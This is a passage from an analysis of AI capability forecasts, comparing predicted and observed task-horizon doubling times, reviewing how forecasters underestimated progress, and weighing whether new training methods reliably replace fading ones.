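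This prediction looked about right for 12 weeks in the summer of 2026, when no model set a new record on the ECI. Then GPT-6 Astra brought the frontier back to the trend and Claude Fable 5.2 went above it. The doubling time of about 3.6 months reported from METR's November suite doesn't look like a return to seven months either, though the tasks are different. So the predicted dates were too early, at least for the frontier as a whole. The proposed mechanism may still be right, because reinforcement learning could be giving less improvement per unit of compute while larger pretrained models and AI-assisted research make up the difference. No public data separate these effects.

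Another point in the forum post is that a slowdown would not erase the lead gained during a faster period. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leave the horizon about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven. If the old pace then returns, that lead is still worth two years of progress at the old pace. A forecaster who correctly predicts the return to the old slope but draws it from the old starting point will therefore expect each later horizon two years too late.

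The same post was too cautious about AI's effect on research. It assumed that models would need horizons of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had already roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best reported horizon was about a working week, with most of the acceleration credited to AI.

Forecasters who extended the fast trend did better, though they were not always right. In January 2026 an AI forecaster who has since joined METR predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and the forecaster raised the estimate to allow for the chance that the recent, faster trend was real. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later and solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least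 once. The forecaster then called the prediction much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is roughly comparable, the result is about 40 hours. That is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, less than half the revised forecast, and close to the 37 hours that a 131-day doubling time gives. The comparison spans two task suites, so it can rank the forecasts only roughly, but the revision looks like an overreaction to one very uncertain estimate.

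In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

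The FrontierMath miss looks worse than it is, because scores change fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range. That doesn't explain the errors on revenue, though, and nearly all the errors are in the same direction. A more serious limitation is that the 18 months fall within one period of fast progress, when anyone who extended a steep trend would have scored well. A review ending in February 2024, after a year without progress at the frontier, would have favoured the forecasters who now look worst. Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters adjust too slowly after a speed-up, but they can't show that extending a steep trend works better in general.

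### One invention, or a steady supply?

How likely a future plateau seems depends partly on how one explains what happened in 2024. One view is that progress narrowly avoided a slowdown because reasoning models happened to arrive as the gains from pretraining were running out. If so, there may be no replacement when the next method's gains shrink. The opposite view is that researchers turn to a new method whenever an old one yields less, so progress at the frontier is a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens.

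In a forum discussion of the two views, one contributor argued that scaling up pretraining still improves models, and only seemed to have stopped working in late 2024 because hardly any released model had used much more compute than GPT-4. By this account, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the first to improve capability by combining larger pretraining with up-to-date reinforcement learning, at perhaps 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, and the models of 2028 to 2030 might reach 900 times. At 8 points for each tenfold increase, going from 12 times to 900 would add about 15 points over three or four years, so progress would continue at about 4 points a year, well below the recent pace.

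Another contributor blamed the data. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, so beyond some size the model may lower its prediction error by memorising obscure facts without becoming cleverer. GPT-4.5's large gain on factual questions fits this explanation, but its gain on competition mathematics was slightly larger, and memorising obscure facts doesn't easily explain that.

The strongest evidence that progress would have continued without reasoning models is that non-reasoning models were already improving by almost 11 points a year in 2024, and that improvement began before o1. Without reasoning models, the frontier would have been perhaps 8 points lower in August 2025, but still rising. Reasoning training doesn't look like a lucky accident either. DeepSeek researchers had published the main algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1-preview, and Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek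 all had strong reasoning models within seven months after it. Imitation explains some of that speed, so the method may still have been hard to find.

The frontier stood still for 50 weeks after GPT-4, which counts against the opposing view that new methods arrive as soon as old ones fade. Developers did find better methods during that time, but used them largely to make models cheaper. So even if new methods reliably replace old ones, they may come a year late or be used for something other than raising scores.

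We also have very few cases to generalise from. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. If we count the fading of pretraining as a trial and the arrival of reasoning training as its success, the chance that a new method arrives the next time progress fades is two thirds. If pretraining never faded, there have been no trials, and the formula gives a half.

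It would also take a long time to tell which of the two views is right. Suppose that the gains from reinforcement learning fade at the end of 2026 and nothing replaces them, so the frontier rises by 6 to 11 points a year, as it did for non-reasoning models. Starting from Epoch's 168.8, it would reach 175 to 180 by December 2027. If new methods kept arriving and the slope didn't change, it would reach 183, which is only 3 points above the top of that range and within the error of a single score. By December 2028, the frontier would reach 181 to 191 in the first case and 197 in the second.
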